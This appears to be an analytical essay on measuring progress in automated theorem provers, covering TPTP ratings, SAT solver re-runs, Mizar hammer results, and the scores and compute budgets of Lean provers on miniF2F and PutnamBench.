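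The argument is weaker when a prover can spend its extra time on different strategies (combinations of settings). Chvalovský, Suda and Urban (2026), in *Teaching Vampire New Tricks*, tested Vampire on 15,500 TPTP theorems without arithmetic. Its default strategy solved 8,574 of them (55%) in about 12 seconds each. A 20-day search then produced 569 strategies that together solved 12,720 (82%). The best schedule the researchers found for running these strategies solved 68% of the problems within 12 seconds and needed about half an hour per problem to reach 82%.

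The longer run uses about 147 times as much computing as the short one, or a little over seven doublings, and solves 14 percentage points more of the problems, about 2 points per doubling. The maintainers are right that this is a small gain for so much extra computing. But the whole library gained only 1.8 points between 2015 and 2023, so one or two doublings would not be negligible in comparison. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the first is for a single prover whose strategies the researchers selected on these same problems, and the second is for all provers together.

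The test hardware changed more before 2014 than after it. Until 2010, developers ran the tests on their own machines and sent in the results. The maintainers then ran them on servers in Miami, and since 2014 they have used two clusters of similar speed. Faster computers may therefore explain part of the slowdown, because they could have contributed to the earlier gains but not much to the later ones. The ratings alone are not enough to measure this effect.

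### Possible reasons for the slowdown

The maintainers suggest several reasons for the slowdown without claiming to know which are right. One is that new provers with unusual methods, such as Twee and Zipperposition, solve some problems that others cannot but fail on many ordinary ones, which raises the ratings of those ordinary problems. This does not explain the whole slowdown, because the share of problems solved, which does not depend on how many provers fail, also grew slowly, by about a quarter of a percentage point a year. The AI Index series slowed down too.

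The slowdown may also have occurred because developers extended their provers to new kinds of problem instead of improving them on the old ones. In 2015 E and iProver could read only first-order problems without types. E added typed problems in 2017 and higher-order ones in 2019, iProver added typed arithmetic in 2021, and Vampire's developers worked on higher-order logic from 2019. If this explains the slowdown, the newer kinds of problem should have gained more than the older ones. Higher-order theorems gained 2.9 percentage points and typed arithmetic 9.8, compared with 2.1 for ordinary first-order theorems. However, typed theorems without arithmetic lost 2.3 points, so the results only partly fit this explanation. We also do not know how developers would otherwise have spent their time.

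Developers may also focus on whichever divisions the competition offers. It had a division for effectively propositional problems from 2001 to 2019, and several developers, especially iProver's, optimised their programs for it. After the division ended, the number of these problems solved kept rising for several releases before dropping in 2023. The continuing effects of earlier work could explain that delay, but so could the shortage of unsolved problems, since provers already solved 95% of the class. The division returned in 2025, according to CIIRC CTU. A clear fall in the ratings of these problems over the next few years would support the idea that developers follow the divisions.

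Two further suggested explanations for the slowdown concern where developers put their effort. One is that the leading provers attract the best developers and are now so strong that a newcomer needs years of work to compete. Maria Paola Bonacina, a researcher in the field, has spoken of a "crisis of growth". The other is that SMT solvers have drawn attention away from theorem provers. Vampire itself has entered the SMT solvers' competition since 2016. The ratings don't record who worked on what, so they aren't a direct test of either suggestion, but there are reasons to doubt both. Vampire was already winning divisions in 1999 and kept doing so through the good years from 2008 to 2013, so its dominance alone does not explain why progress slowed afterwards. Much of the gain in arithmetic came after Vampire's developers built the SMT solver Z3 into it, so work on SMT solvers has helped theorem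 provers as well as competing with them.

The maintainers also mention the old criticism that the competition favours small improvements. This is hard to test with the ratings, because they began a year after the competition and so include no period without it.

### Machine learning since 2023

Researchers have since tested the machine learning explanation more thoroughly than the others. Much of the machine learning work before 2023 involved training programs on large collections of similar problems with a shared vocabulary, such as the theorems in one proof assistant's library. The maintainers argued that such training does not directly help with TPTP, where problems come from many sources and the same symbol can mean different things in different problems.

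Suda (2025), in *Efficient Neural Clause-Selection Reinforcement*, trained a network on TPTP to score formulas, and Vampire always picks the highest-scoring formula to work on next. After each round of attempts, training raises the scores of formulas that ended up in a proof relative to others that were available at the same time, and the updated network guides the next round. The network cannot use symbol names, so it scores formulas by their structure and the steps that produced them. Suda trained it on 15,000 problems and tested it on the other 4,477. Vampire solved 20% more of these with the network than with its default strategy, in about ten seconds per problem, even though running the network took about a third of the computing.

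In a longer experiment on the whole first-order library, the guided prover solved 130 problems with a rating of 1.00. Suda checked their histories and found that only 49 had never been solved before. Provers had solved the other 81 at some point but later stopped solving them. A forecaster who counted all 130 as new would have overstated the advance by a factor of nearly three, although 49 first solutions from changing one strategy is still impressive.

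Chvalovský and colleagues then tested whether such training carries over from one collection to another, using TPTP and three sets of problems exported from the proof assistants Mizar, Isabelle and Rocq (formerly Coq). Training a network on one collection raised the number of unseen problems solved from that same collection by 25% for Isabelle, 94% for Rocq and 101% for Mizar. On the other collections, networks ended up doing worse than Vampire's default strategy, except that a network trained on TPTP helped with Mizar problems. However, TPTP contains 1,840 problems from Mizar, and the advantage disappeared when the researchers removed these and trained a new network.

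This supports the maintainers' argument that progress on one collection does not necessarily lead to progress on TPTP. The researchers suspect that the networks learn to handle the way formulas are written in each collection more than they learn how to find proofs in general. Training one network on all four collections took 17 days and gave nearly the same results as four separate networks, so a single network can handle several kinds of problem if its training includes them all.

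The gains also shrink when Vampire can use many strategies. Adding guided strategies to the 569 ordinary ones raised the number of problems solved by 12.2% at 12 seconds, but by only 4.1% without that limit. Users rarely want to wait half an hour, so they would notice the larger gain. The library's record would mainly reflect the smaller one, since it counts what any prover can solve within a generous time limit. Neural guidance could therefore make provers much more useful without ending the slowdown in the ratings.

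The ratings have continued to change since 2023. Sutcliffe's release notes for June 2026 list 16,289 changed ratings, more than half of the library, without separating rises from falls. TPTP published version 10.0.0 on 8 November 2026. A new assessment would still have to account for the tuning of provers to the library. For example, SnakeForV owes its gains to an automatic search for strategies that solve TPTP problems, and those strategies may do less well elsewhere. After an early study of progress in the late 1990s, TPTP listed as future work an experiment that could settle the matter by running old and new provers on problems their developers had not seen.

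## Old and new provers compared on the same problems

Running old and new provers on unseen problems is difficult because few old programs still work. Researchers have come close in two fields. Specialists in SAT solving have revived solvers from the 1990s and run them beside current ones, and several teams have tested classical provers on one version of the Mizar library since 2013. Because the problems stay fixed in both cases, we can compare programs ten or twenty years apart.

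### SAT solvers on a 1999 and a 2019 computer

SAT solvers suit such comparisons because their standard input format dates from 1993, so a program from 1996 can read a problem from 2012. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, tested whether hardware or software had contributed more to two decades of progress. They ran solvers from 1996 to 2003 on a computer bought in 2019, and solvers from 2016 to 2019 on a computer from 1999. The old computer had a Pentium III processor at 467 MHz, and the new one had Xeon processors at up to 3 GHz. Each solver had 900 seconds and 512 megabytes of memory per problem.

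In a corrected version from 2021, Fichte and colleagues checked whether the solvers' answers were right, which they had not done at first, and used a different selection of old solvers. The table shows how many of the 200 problems each solver solved on the old computer and on the new one.

| Solver | First version: old / new computer | Corrected version: old / new computer |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 / 76 | not included |
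| zChaff (2001) | 48 / 71 | not included |
| siege (2003) | 37 / 93 | 43 / 96 |
| Jerusat (2003) | not included | 38 / 71 |
| Forklift (2003) | not included | 43 / 105 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 / 188 | 105 / 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 / 190 | 100 / 184 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 / 195 | 72 / 187 |

Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2023) call the first version of the comparison "bogus" in *The SAT Museum*, mainly because zChaff and Grasp had given wrong answers. Both declared one problem satisfiable that all the other solvers found unsatisfiable, and zChaff did so within 0.1 seconds, before making any choices in its search. A quick wrong answer counts as a solution on both slow and fast computers, which may be why Grasp seemed to solve only three more problems with 20 years of better hardware.

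Removing the errors narrowed the gap between the two sides, although Biere and colleagues had expected it to make the new solvers look much better. In the first version, the new solvers on the old computer solved 94 problems on average and the old solvers on the new computer solved 80. In the corrected version, the averages are 92 and 91, largely because Forklift is a much stronger solver than zChaff or Grasp. The comparison therefore depends heavily on which old solvers the researchers include.

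The corrected averages can also be used to divide the credit between hardware and software:

| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Solvers from 2003 | 41 | 91 |
| Solvers from 2016 to 2019 | 92 | 186 |

The number of problems solved rose by 145, from 41 to 186. If we replace the computer first, hardware accounts for 49 of these and software for 96. If we replace the solvers first, software accounts for 51 and hardware for 94. Averaging over the two orders, as the Shapley value does for provers, gives 71.5 for hardware and 73.5 for software.

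About 45 of the 145 problems needed both the new computer and the new solver. For example, if a problem would take the old solver 60,000 seconds on the old computer, and the new computer and new solver are each ten times faster, either one alone cuts the time to 6,000 seconds, which is still over the limit. Together they cut it to 600. A claim such as "half of the progress came from software" therefore depends partly on how one chooses to divide the credit for these problems.

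The table also makes the effects of hardware and software look more separate than they are. MapleSat19 won the 2019 competition, but on the old computer it solved fewer problems than Glucose or CaDiCaL, and fewer than siege solved on the new computer. Fichte and colleagues had no good explanation for this, but they suspected MapleSat19's developers had tuned it to modern hardware.

Their first version also included several solvers by the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who wrote them all in the same plain style, so differences in programming skill matter less. One uses simple backtracking, setting variables to true or false one at a time and undoing its latest choice when it reaches a contradiction. Another adds clause learning. After each contradiction, it finds the choices that caused it and records a new condition that rules out the same combination later. The backtracking solver solved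 6 problems on the old computer and 4 on the new one, while the clause-learning solver went from 31 to 98. Faster hardware did not help backtracking until Knuth's preprocessor simplified the formulas first, which raised its total from 4 problems to 45. Nobody had checked these answers, but the differences are probably too large for a few errors to explain.

The choice of problems limits all of these results. Fichte and colleagues rejected a collection from the early 1990s because Glucose solved nearly every problem in it within a second. They also rejected the newest competition problems, many of which were too large for the old computer. They chose a set that developers had often used for tuning, made up mostly of medium-difficulty problems from competitions up to about 2012. It leaves out the very large problems on which modern software might have the greatest advantage.

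The set is also close to saturation for modern solvers. MiniSat, a solver from 2008, solved 178 of the 200 problems on the new computer in the first version, and the best solver from 2019 solved 195. Anyone relying on this test alone might conclude that SAT solvers had hardly improved since 2008.

### The SAT Museum

Karem Sakallah and João Marques-Silva, who developed the solver Grasp together, have both argued that SAT solving has had no major breakthrough in close to two decades. Biere and colleagues set up the SAT Museum partly to answer them. It is a collection of restored solvers that includes most of the competition winners since 2002 and two older programs. They ran all the solvers on identical computers, with a limit of 5,000 seconds per problem, using problems from six competitions between 2002 and 2022.

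*30 Years of Faster and Faster SAT Solving* (Biere, Fleury and colleagues, 2024) added the problems from 2004 and 2023 and 5,355 problems from the competition's 2022 anniversary track. The table shows how many problems some of the solvers solved in each set.

| Solver | 2004 set (324) | 2022 set (400) | 2023 set (400) | Anniversary set (5,355) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1997) | 5 | 7 | 15 | 795 |
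| zChaff (2004) | 113 | 32 | 57 | 1,890 |
| SatELite-GTI (2005) | 165 | 148 | 110 | 2,598 |
| MiniSat (2008) | 210 | 190 | 141 | 3,027 |
| Glucose (2011) | 246 | 191 | 165 | 3,214 |
| MapleCOMSPS (2016) | 247 | 237 | 181 | 3,570 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 255 | 266 | 256 | 3,784 |
| Kissat (2020) | 264 | 276 | 220 | 3,886 |
| Kissat-MAB-HyWalk (2022) | 263 | 281 | 232 | 3,930 |
| SBVA-CaDiCaL (2023) | 261 | 272 | 285 | 3,906 |

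These results are strong evidence that solvers improved over the two decades. On the anniversary set, BerkMin, a solver from 2003, solved about 40% of the problems, while the 2023 winner solved about 73%. Tuning does not explain the whole improvement, since MiniSat (2008) solved 141 problems from the 2023 set and the 2022 winner solved 232, and most problems in that set were new to the developers of both solvers.

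But Sakallah and Marques-Silva are right that progress has slowed. On the anniversary set, the gain from Grasp to MiniSat (2008) is 2.0 in log-odds over 11 years, or 0.18 a year. From MiniSat to the 2022 winner it is 0.75 over 14 years, or 0.05 a year. Solvers clearly kept getting better, though whether the later improvements include a "major breakthrough" depends on what counts as one.

Biere and colleagues find that yearly progress is mostly slow, with a jump every three to five years. The clearest jump came around 2005 and 2006, when developers began to simplify formulas before the search. One method is to eliminate variables. If x occurs only in "x or d" and "not x or a", at least one of a and d must be true whatever the value of x, so the solver can replace both conditions with "a or d" and drop x. BerkMin solved 77 problems in the 2022 set, while SatELite-GTI, which combined an earlier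 MiniSat with such a preprocessor, solved 148. The second jump is less clear, because it appears with the 2016 solvers on the older problem sets and with the 2019 solvers on the newer ones.

The 2023 results show that the choice of problems can easily create a jump. On the 2023 set, that year's winner solved 53 more problems than the 2022 winner, which equals eight years of progress at the 2008 to 2022 average of about 6.5 problems a year. But on the 2022 set, the 2023 winner solved nine fewer problems than the 2022 winner. CaDiCaL, the 2019 solver whose design the 2023 winner built on, also solved 24 more of the 2023 problems than the 2022 winner did, so a four-year-old program that happened to suit these problems could achieve nearly half of the apparent jump.

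The winner's new technique shortens formulas by adding variables. For example, six conditions pair each of a, b and c with each of d and e ("a or d", "a or e" and so on). They all hold exactly when a, b and c are all true, or d and e are both true. With a new variable x, the solver can express this in five conditions: if x is true, so are a, b and c (three conditions), and if x is false, d and e are true (two). Large formulas with many such patterns can shrink considerably. Entrants contribute problems to the competition, and Biere and colleagues suspect that several teams submitted problems on which techniques like this do well.

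The museum's curators also acknowledge a conflict of interest. They organise the competition or enter solvers in it, so they benefit from evidence of progress. They tested solvers on problem sets from different years partly to answer the objection that recent competitions choose problems that favour recent solvers. Solvers showed the same progress on the 2011 set as on the others.

Progress on competition problems doesn't always carry over to other uses. Biere and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which Marques-Silva and two co-authors ran competition winners from 2016 to 2020 inside programs that solve optimisation problems by calling a SAT solver many times. With two exceptions, the winners did no better than MiniSat on these families of problems. But CaDiCaL beat MiniSat by a wide margin in another application that calls a solver many times, finding the variables that have the same value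 in every solution.

### Solving times on repeated problems

Counting solved problems misses any improvement on problems that solvers could already solve. Grace (2013) measured time instead in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. She took 189 problems that appeared in two consecutive SAT competitions between 2007 and 2011 and compared the best time by any solver in each competition. On average, the best time fell by 35% in two years, or 19% a year.

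Changes in solution time varied widely around this average. Some problems could now be solved almost instantly, others took about as long as before, and a few took two to ten times longer. The yearly reduction was 13% between 2007 and 2009 and 36% between 2009 and 2011. The competition changed its computers before the 2011 contest, but Grace doubts that this explains the whole difference.

Provers improved by 24% a year on problems that had taken more than 100 seconds, compared with 9% on those that had taken less than one second. Chance could explain part of this difference. If solving times vary randomly, a problem with an unusually long time in one contest will probably have a shorter one in the next, and a problem with an unusually short time will probably have a longer one.

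The report also shows that examples picked in hindsight can mislead. Marques-Silva compiled a list of problems to illustrate the progress of SAT solvers. One of them took 1,805 seconds in 1994 and 0.11 seconds in 1996, a 16,000-fold improvement in two years. Another on the same list was still unsolved after 3,000 seconds in 2001. Grace therefore trusts competitions more than retrospective lists, and problems chosen early more than those chosen after solvers had improved on them.

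She estimated that software had contributed 50 to 100% as much as hardware across all six fields, which also included chess and Go, factoring, physics simulation, optimisation and machine learning. The time leap result, with hardware and software about equal, is at the top of that range. She also described progress as relatively smooth on a scale of years. For SAT solvers, however, three competitions give only two intervals, which is too little data to tell whether progress was steady or came in jumps. The yearly improvement in the second interval was nearly three times that in the first.

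### Two settings for the Mizar library

Since 2013, researchers have used the same version of the Mizar library, which has nearly 58,000 theorems. They translate these theorems into first-order logic for classical provers. Every theorem has a human-written proof, so a perfect prover could score 100%.

Researchers test provers on it in two settings. In the easier one, the prover receives the earlier theorems that the human proof used, along with background facts. A typical problem then has about 330 formulas, and the human author explicitly cited only 12 of them. In the other, called the hammer setting, the prover must choose what to use from everything earlier in the library, which contains about 150,000 formulas in total. This is closer to how someone would use a prover on a new theorem.

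The table keeps the settings apart and distinguishes a single method from a combination.

| Year | Hammer setting, best single method | Hammer setting, combination within 420 seconds | Human-chosen premises available, any run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | | | about 40% |
| 2012 | 18% | | |
| 2013 | 27.3% | 40.6% | 56.2% |
| 2021 | about 40% | 58.4% | 75.5% |
| 2024 | | | 80.7% |

The 2013 figures come from Kaliszyk and Urban (2013), who combined 14 methods and ran each for 30 seconds, or 420 seconds in total. *MizAR 60 for Mizar 50* (Jakubův, Chvalovský and colleagues, 2023) reports experiments with the same total time, finished in 2021. Those experiments largely completed one part of a public bet that Urban had offered in 2014. The success rate rose by 18 percentage points in eight years, or 0.09 a year in log-odds. By 2021 the best single method proved about as many theorems in 30 seconds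 as the 14 methods of 2013 together had in 420.

The two hammer tests differ in training data and hardware. In 2013, each method learned only from proofs that came earlier in the library than the theorem it was trying to prove. Most of the 2021 methods could also learn from later proofs, which Jakubův and colleagues say makes the task slightly easier. The 2021 test also used faster processors, as well as graphics cards to run neural networks. The cards seem to have mattered little, because a version that used simpler models on ordinary processors scored only about two points lower on other problems.

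The 2021 result, however, comes from a stricter test. Jakubův and colleagues set aside 2,896 theorems, about 5% of the library, and did not use them for training or for choosing the combination. The combination proved 60.4% of the theorems used to select it and 58.4% of those set aside. The standard error of the second figure is about 0.9 points, so chance cannot explain the improvement since 2013.

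### What learning added

Machine learning entered these systems at three points: choosing premises, inventing strategies and guiding the search.

The choice of premises matters because irrelevant formulas make the search much larger. A premise selector ranks the available theorems for a new problem based on which ones helped to prove similar statements. In one test by Jakubův and colleagues, the same prover solved 1,089 problems with premises from a neural network and 870 with premises from a simpler method that searched for the most similar statements.

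A good selector can also find an easier proof than the human one. One theorem in the library states that if m and n are prime and m divides the nth Fibonacci number, F(n), then m divides no smaller Fibonacci number. The Mizar proof takes 122 lines and uses induction, and the provers could not reproduce it. The selector found an earlier theorem, which states that gcd(F(a), F(b)) = F(gcd(a, b)). If m also divided F(k) for some k between 1 and n − 1, it would divide F(1), because n is prime and so gcd(k, n) = 1. But F(1) = 1, which no prime divides.

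A program invents strategies by taking an existing combination of settings, finding the problems on which it does best, and adjusting the settings to do even better on those. The adjusted strategy often solves other problems as well. Guidance works much as it does in Suda's version of Vampire. Jakubův and colleagues trained a version of the prover E, called ENIGMA, on past proofs, and the trained model typically picks the next formula to process about half the time. They repeated the cycle of proving and learning for many months, until they had more than three million proofs to train on.

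They also compared several provers that all had access to the same learned premise selections. Each had 420 seconds per theorem:

| Prover | Theorems proved |
|---|---|
| E, default settings | 49.4% |
| Vampire, competition settings | 53.0% |
| E with invented strategies | 54.6% |
| E guided by decision trees (ENIGMA) | 55.6% |
| E guided by neural networks (ENIGMA) | 57.7% |

These percentages are slightly optimistic because the researchers picked the best combination of runs for each prover on the same theorems. Kaliszyk and Urban had already used invented strategies for E in 2013, so their 40.6% is best compared with the third row. This comparison suggests that most of the gain in the hammer setting came from better premise selection and from dividing the time into more and shorter runs, while guidance added about three points. These contributions are not fully independent, because much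 of the premise selectors' training data came from proofs that the guided provers had found.

Guidance makes a much larger difference when only one strategy runs. With the human-chosen premises and 120 seconds, ENIGMA proved 59.7% of the library and ordinary E proved 38.2%. Chvalovský and colleagues' results for Vampire follow the same pattern.

### Unions of many runs

The percentages with human-chosen premises are higher, but they combine the results of many systems. A theorem counts as proved if any run by any system ever proved it, with no limit on the total time. Some of the runs also used premises that a program had chosen, as in the Fibonacci example. In an email that Rute (2024) posted with permission in *Percentage of Mizar theorems solved*, Urban wrote that the 75% figure covers all attempts, including those with human premises, while the 58.4% figure comes from fully automatic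 runs with a time limit.

Counting a problem as solved if any prover solves it can raise a score considerably without any better method. If three provers each solve half of the problems and their failures are unrelated, together they solve 87.5%. Real provers tend to fail on the same problems, so the effect is smaller but still large. Kaliszyk and Urban tried 70 methods on a sample of 1,930 theorems in the hammer setting. The best single method proved 28.5%, the best 14 together proved 44%, and all 70 together proved 50%. All three percentages are for the same technology in the same year. Similarly, 25 solvers in a study by Rute together proved 50% of the test theorems, almost twice as many as the best one alone.

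The rise from 75.5% to 80.7% shows how much a union can gain from variety. In *Solving Hard Mizar Problems with Instantiation and Strategy Invention*, Jakubův, Janota and Urban (2024) proved 3,021 of the 14,163 theorems that no prover had proved before. They used cvc5, an SMT solver that substitutes particular objects into "for all" statements. About half of the new theorems, 1,534, needed only strategies that cvc5's developers had already prepared for CASC. The rest needed newly invented strategies, different translations of the problems or other premises.

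More time also helped cvc5 far more than it helps most classical provers. When the limit was raised from 60 to 600 seconds, its best strategy solved almost 50% more problems, compared with 11% more for E. TPTP's argument that extra time adds few solutions therefore applies less to some kinds of program than to others.

A union is still a reasonable measure of what the whole field can prove, as long as we compare it with other unions. The Mizar union grew by 0.88 in log-odds from 2013 to 2021 and by 0.31 from 2021 to 2024, or about 0.11 a year in both periods. If we also count a TPTP problem as solved once any prover has solved it, the gain from 2015 to 2023, the period of TPTP's slowdown, was 0.25, or 0.03 a year. Classical provers improved about three times as fast on Mizar as on TPTP. One likely reason is that Mizar's theorems share a vocabulary, whereas TPTP's problems come from many sources.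 Another is that the same researchers spent years working on the Mizar library.

### Lost programs and dated problems

A re-run can include only programs that still exist. The early SAT competitions did not require entrants to publish their code, and many links to old solvers no longer work. The developer of siege has retired, and its source code seems to be lost, so only compiled versions remain. Fichte and colleagues could not get BerkMin to run on a modern system, and the museum's curators needed help from BerkMin's developers to recover it. The curators have also written nearly 10,000 lines of patches to make old solvers compile and to remove bugs. These patches make the comparison fairer to the old methods, but the repaired programs may perform better than the originals.

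Even repaired programs can fail for reasons unrelated to their methods. zChaff (2004) stopped before the time limit without an answer in 85 of 400 runs on the 2022 problems, compared with 3 of 324 runs on the 2004 problems. Newer problems are often much larger, and some old solvers had fixed limits on the size of their input. Part of the improvement that the museum measures on recent problems therefore comes from better engineering rather than better search.

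Old problems have the opposite drawback, because they leave little room for later progress to show. The 2023 winner solved 15 more problems than Glucose (2011) on the 2004 set, a gain of 5 percentage points, and 120 more on the 2023 set, a gain of 30 points. Both comparisons used the same programs, computers and time limit. The older set probably understates the progress because its remaining unsolved problems are very hard, and the newer set probably overstates it because entrants submitted problems that suited their own solvers.

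The best safeguard is to test a prover on problems written after its development ended. Jakubův and colleagues did this with 13,370 theorems from 242 articles added later to the Mizar library. More than half of these theorems contained terms that were not in ENIGMA's training data. ENIGMA still proved 58% more of the new theorems than ordinary E, compared with 56% more on the old library, so its advantage did not depend on having seen the vocabulary. It probably helped that ENIGMA's network ignores symbol names and uses only the structure of the formulas.

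However, ENIGMA proved only 44% of the new theorems, compared with 60% of the old library, and E's rate fell from 38% to 28%. E had not trained on the old library, so its drop suggests that the new theorems are harder. A forecaster who expected ENIGMA to keep its 60% success rate on newly written mathematics would have been about 15 percentage points too optimistic, even though its relative advantage over E barely changed.

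## Lean benchmarks from first scores to full marks

Lean provers have a much shorter record than classical provers, but their scores have risen much further. The best score on miniF2F rose from under a third of the problems in 2021 to all but one in 2025. On the harder PutnamBench, provers solved one problem in 2024 and all 672 in August 2026. The problems stayed almost the same throughout, so the rise cannot be explained by the selection of easier problems, as it sometimes can in a competition. But each team chose how much to spend per problem, and the amounts differed enormously.

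### miniF2F, 2021 to 2025

miniF2F contains 488 problems, from school exams such as the American AMC and AIME up to the International Mathematical Olympiad. Half of them are for validation during development, and the published scores cover the other 244. Manrique, Xia and Szeider (2026), in *SqueezeBench*, put the best score on these problems at 29.2% in 2021, the year the benchmark came out, and at 99.6% four years later. The later score belongs to Seed-Prover, from the Chinese company ByteDance, and leaves one problem unsolved. These two end points alone cannot tell us whether progress between them was steady.

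By 2025 several provers were close to the top. The scores below come from *MechMath* (2026) and *Goedel-Architect*.

| Prover | Score | Method or number of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 88.9% | 8,192 attempts |
| Kimina-Prover | 92.2% | Further reinforcement learning during the test |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 92.6% | 1,024 attempts, with corrections after errors |
| BFS-Prover-V2 | 95.1% | Step-by-step search with a planner |
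| Seed-Prover | 99.6% | Whole proofs, with light, medium or heavy computing |

The number of attempts can matter more than the choice of model. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) lists scores for the same models with few and many attempts. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 rose from 82.4% to 88.9% with 8,192 attempts. The 8-billion-parameter version of Goedel-Prover-V2 rose from 84.6% to 90.2%, and the 32-billion-parameter version from 88.1% to 92.2%. The smaller version with 8,192 attempts therefore outscored the larger one with few.

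### PutnamBench, 2024 to 2026

PutnamBench takes its problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates. On about 60% of them, contestants must find an answer, such as a number or a formula, and then prove it correct. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *PutnamBench* page, the benchmark stores these answers separately, so a team can either give its prover the answer or make the prover find it. Scores are comparable only if the teams made the same choice.

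Tsoukalas (2024), the benchmark's lead author, announced in July 2024 that the methods tried so far had together solved one of the 640 Lean problems. That problem, from the 1988 competition, is to show that any product ab of two whole numbers greater than 1 equals xy + xz + yz + 1 for some positive whole numbers x, y and z. It is one of the easiest Putnam problems ever set. The language model GPT-4o, with ten attempts per problem, found that x = a − 1, y = b − 1 and z = 1 works, and Lean's automatic tools did the algebra.

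The table shows the results that followed. The early figures for 2025 come from Wizwand's *Formal Theorem Proving on PutnamBench September 2025*, a collection of published results. The company Logical Intelligence reported the figures for its own prover, Aleph.

| Date | Prover | Solved | Share | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | GPT-4o | 1 | 0.2% | −6.5 |
| 2025 | DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 47 | 7% | −2.6 |
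| 2025 | Goedel-Prover-V2 | 86 | 13% | −1.9 |
| 2025 | Seed-Prover | 331 | 50% | 0.0 |
| September 2025 | Hilbert | 462 | 70% | 0.8 |
| November 2025 | Aleph | 500 | 76% | 1.1 |
| December 2025 | Seed-Prover 1.5 | 580 | 88% | 2.0 |
| December 2025 | Aleph | 637 | 95% | 2.9 |
| January 2026 | Aleph | 668 | 99.4% | 5.1 |
| August 2026 | Aleph | 672 | 100% | undefined |

The shares use the benchmark's size at the time, which grew from 640 problems to 660 and then, with the 2025 competition, to 672. Sources also differ by a problem or two on how many each system solved. Requena and colleagues report 329 for Seed-Prover and 581 for Seed-Prover 1.5. Neither difference affects the overall trend.

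The best PutnamBench score rose by 5.5 in log-odds during 2025, from −2.6 to 2.9. Classical provers gained about 0.09 in log-odds a year on the Mizar library in the hammer setting. The two tests are too different for an exact ratio, but even if three-quarters of the PutnamBench gain came from larger budgets, the rest would still be about 15 times the Mizar rate.

### From guided search to agents

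The first Lean provers tested on miniF2F built proofs line by line. A small language model suggested several possible next lines, Lean computed what would remain to be proved after each, and a search program chose which partial proof to extend. This method, called tree search, improved greatly with heavier training. AlphaProof, from Google DeepMind, used it to reach a silver-medal score at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, and later 56% on PutnamBench.

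Other developers used reinforcement learning to train models to write whole proofs. The model attempts many theorems, Lean checks the results, and training makes the model more likely to write proofs like those that passed. This works poorly on hard theorems at first, because almost every attempt fails, leaving few successful proofs to learn from. Requena and colleagues describe several ways around this problem. One team paired its prover with a second model that invents theorems the prover can barely prove. For DeepSeek-Prover-V2, developers split hard theorems into smaller goals and trained the model on the ones it proved. Goedel-Prover-V2 also learned from Lean's error messages. It solved 86 PutnamBench problems, compared with 47 for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which is about 20 times larger.

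The largest gains came when provers began to split theorems into lemmas and repair their proofs many times. *LEAP* (Kung, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes such an agent. Suppose it has to prove that n³ − n is a multiple of 6 for every whole number n. It first tries to write a complete proof. If that fails, it proposes two lemmas, that n³ − n is even and that it is a multiple of 3. It proves the theorem from them and leaves `sorry` as a placeholder for each lemma's proof. If Lean accepts this plan, only the lemmas remain to be proved, and the agent treats each one as a new theorem.

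The agent can also keep a second plan, such as induction on n. Only one plan has to succeed, but every lemma in it needs a proof. The agent stores the lemmas it has proved so that later plans can reuse them. However, a plan can pass Lean's check without being useful, for example if its only lemma restates the theorem. LEAP therefore has a language model judge whether the proposed lemmas are relevant and easier than the original goal.

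Requena and colleagues added these features one at a time to an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5 and tested it on 100 PutnamBench problems. Using Lean's messages to repair a proof helped most, keeping notes on earlier failures came second, and searching the library and the web added less. Asking the model for many independent proofs without feedback hardly helped on the difficult problems.

The other experiment comes from *AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of advanced mathematics from Meta. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 6 of 230 tasks when it had to write each proof in one reply, without tools, and 163 when it worked as an agent that could run Lean. The agent could spend up to $200 per task, so the gain could reflect the larger budget as well as the feedback from Lean. But when the researchers kept the $200 limit and removed only the tools for running Lean, on a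 set of 72 tasks, the number solved fell from 43 or 44 to 4.

Agents also need a strong language model. Hilbert, an agent from researchers at Apple and UC San Diego, solved 462 PutnamBench problems with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro doing the informal reasoning and 88 with the open model gpt-oss-120b, although other settings may also have differed. A new high score may therefore come from a better language model inside an unchanged agent. Outsiders cannot tell how much of Aleph's score comes from its language model and how much from the rest of the agent, because Logical Intelligence has not published Aleph's design.

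### The budget as part of the score

The number of attempts is a poor measure of how much computation an agent used. Aleph's 672 proofs took an average of 2,538 calls to Lean each, with a maximum of 37,061, yet each run on a problem counted as one attempt.

Aleph's record is unusually informative because its developers published the cost of every stage. They first ran it on all problems with a limit of $100 per problem, then ran it again on only the unsolved ones with higher limits. The figures come from four reports with the same title, beginning with Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2025). The average costs include earlier failed attempts, except on problems whose statements the developers corrected. The last average is the difference between the total costs reported in January and August, divided by four.

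| Published | Limit per problem | Newly solved | Average cost of these | Total solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2025 | $100 | 500 | $23 | 500 of 660 |
| 22 December 2025 | $300 | 137 | $168 | 637 of 672 |
| 6 January 2026 | $1,000 | 31 | $349 | 668 of 672 |
| 25 August 2026 | $500 more | 4 | about $1,080 | 672 of 672 |

Aleph's leaderboard score rose from 76% to 99.4% in 37 days. This is a gain of 4.0 on the log-odds scale, nearly as much as the whole rise from DeepSeek-Prover-V2 to Seed-Prover 1.5. Over the same period, the spending limit rose tenfold. Logical Intelligence also switched to more expensive language models for the second run and corrected some faulty statements. The four rows describe one system at different prices, so a forecaster who plotted them as four stages of technical progress would overestimate how fast the technology was improving.

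The same problem affects comparisons between teams. According to Requena and colleagues, Hilbert solved about 46% of PutnamBench with one attempt and 70% with 1,840. Seed-Prover solved 50%, so whether Hilbert did better depends on which Hilbert score we use. Wizwand's *Formal Theorem Proving on PutnamBench*, a table from December 2025, lists some budgets in days of computing on Nvidia's H20 chips, AlphaProof's in days on Google's TPU chips, and Hilbert's in attempts. There is no simple way to convert between these units.

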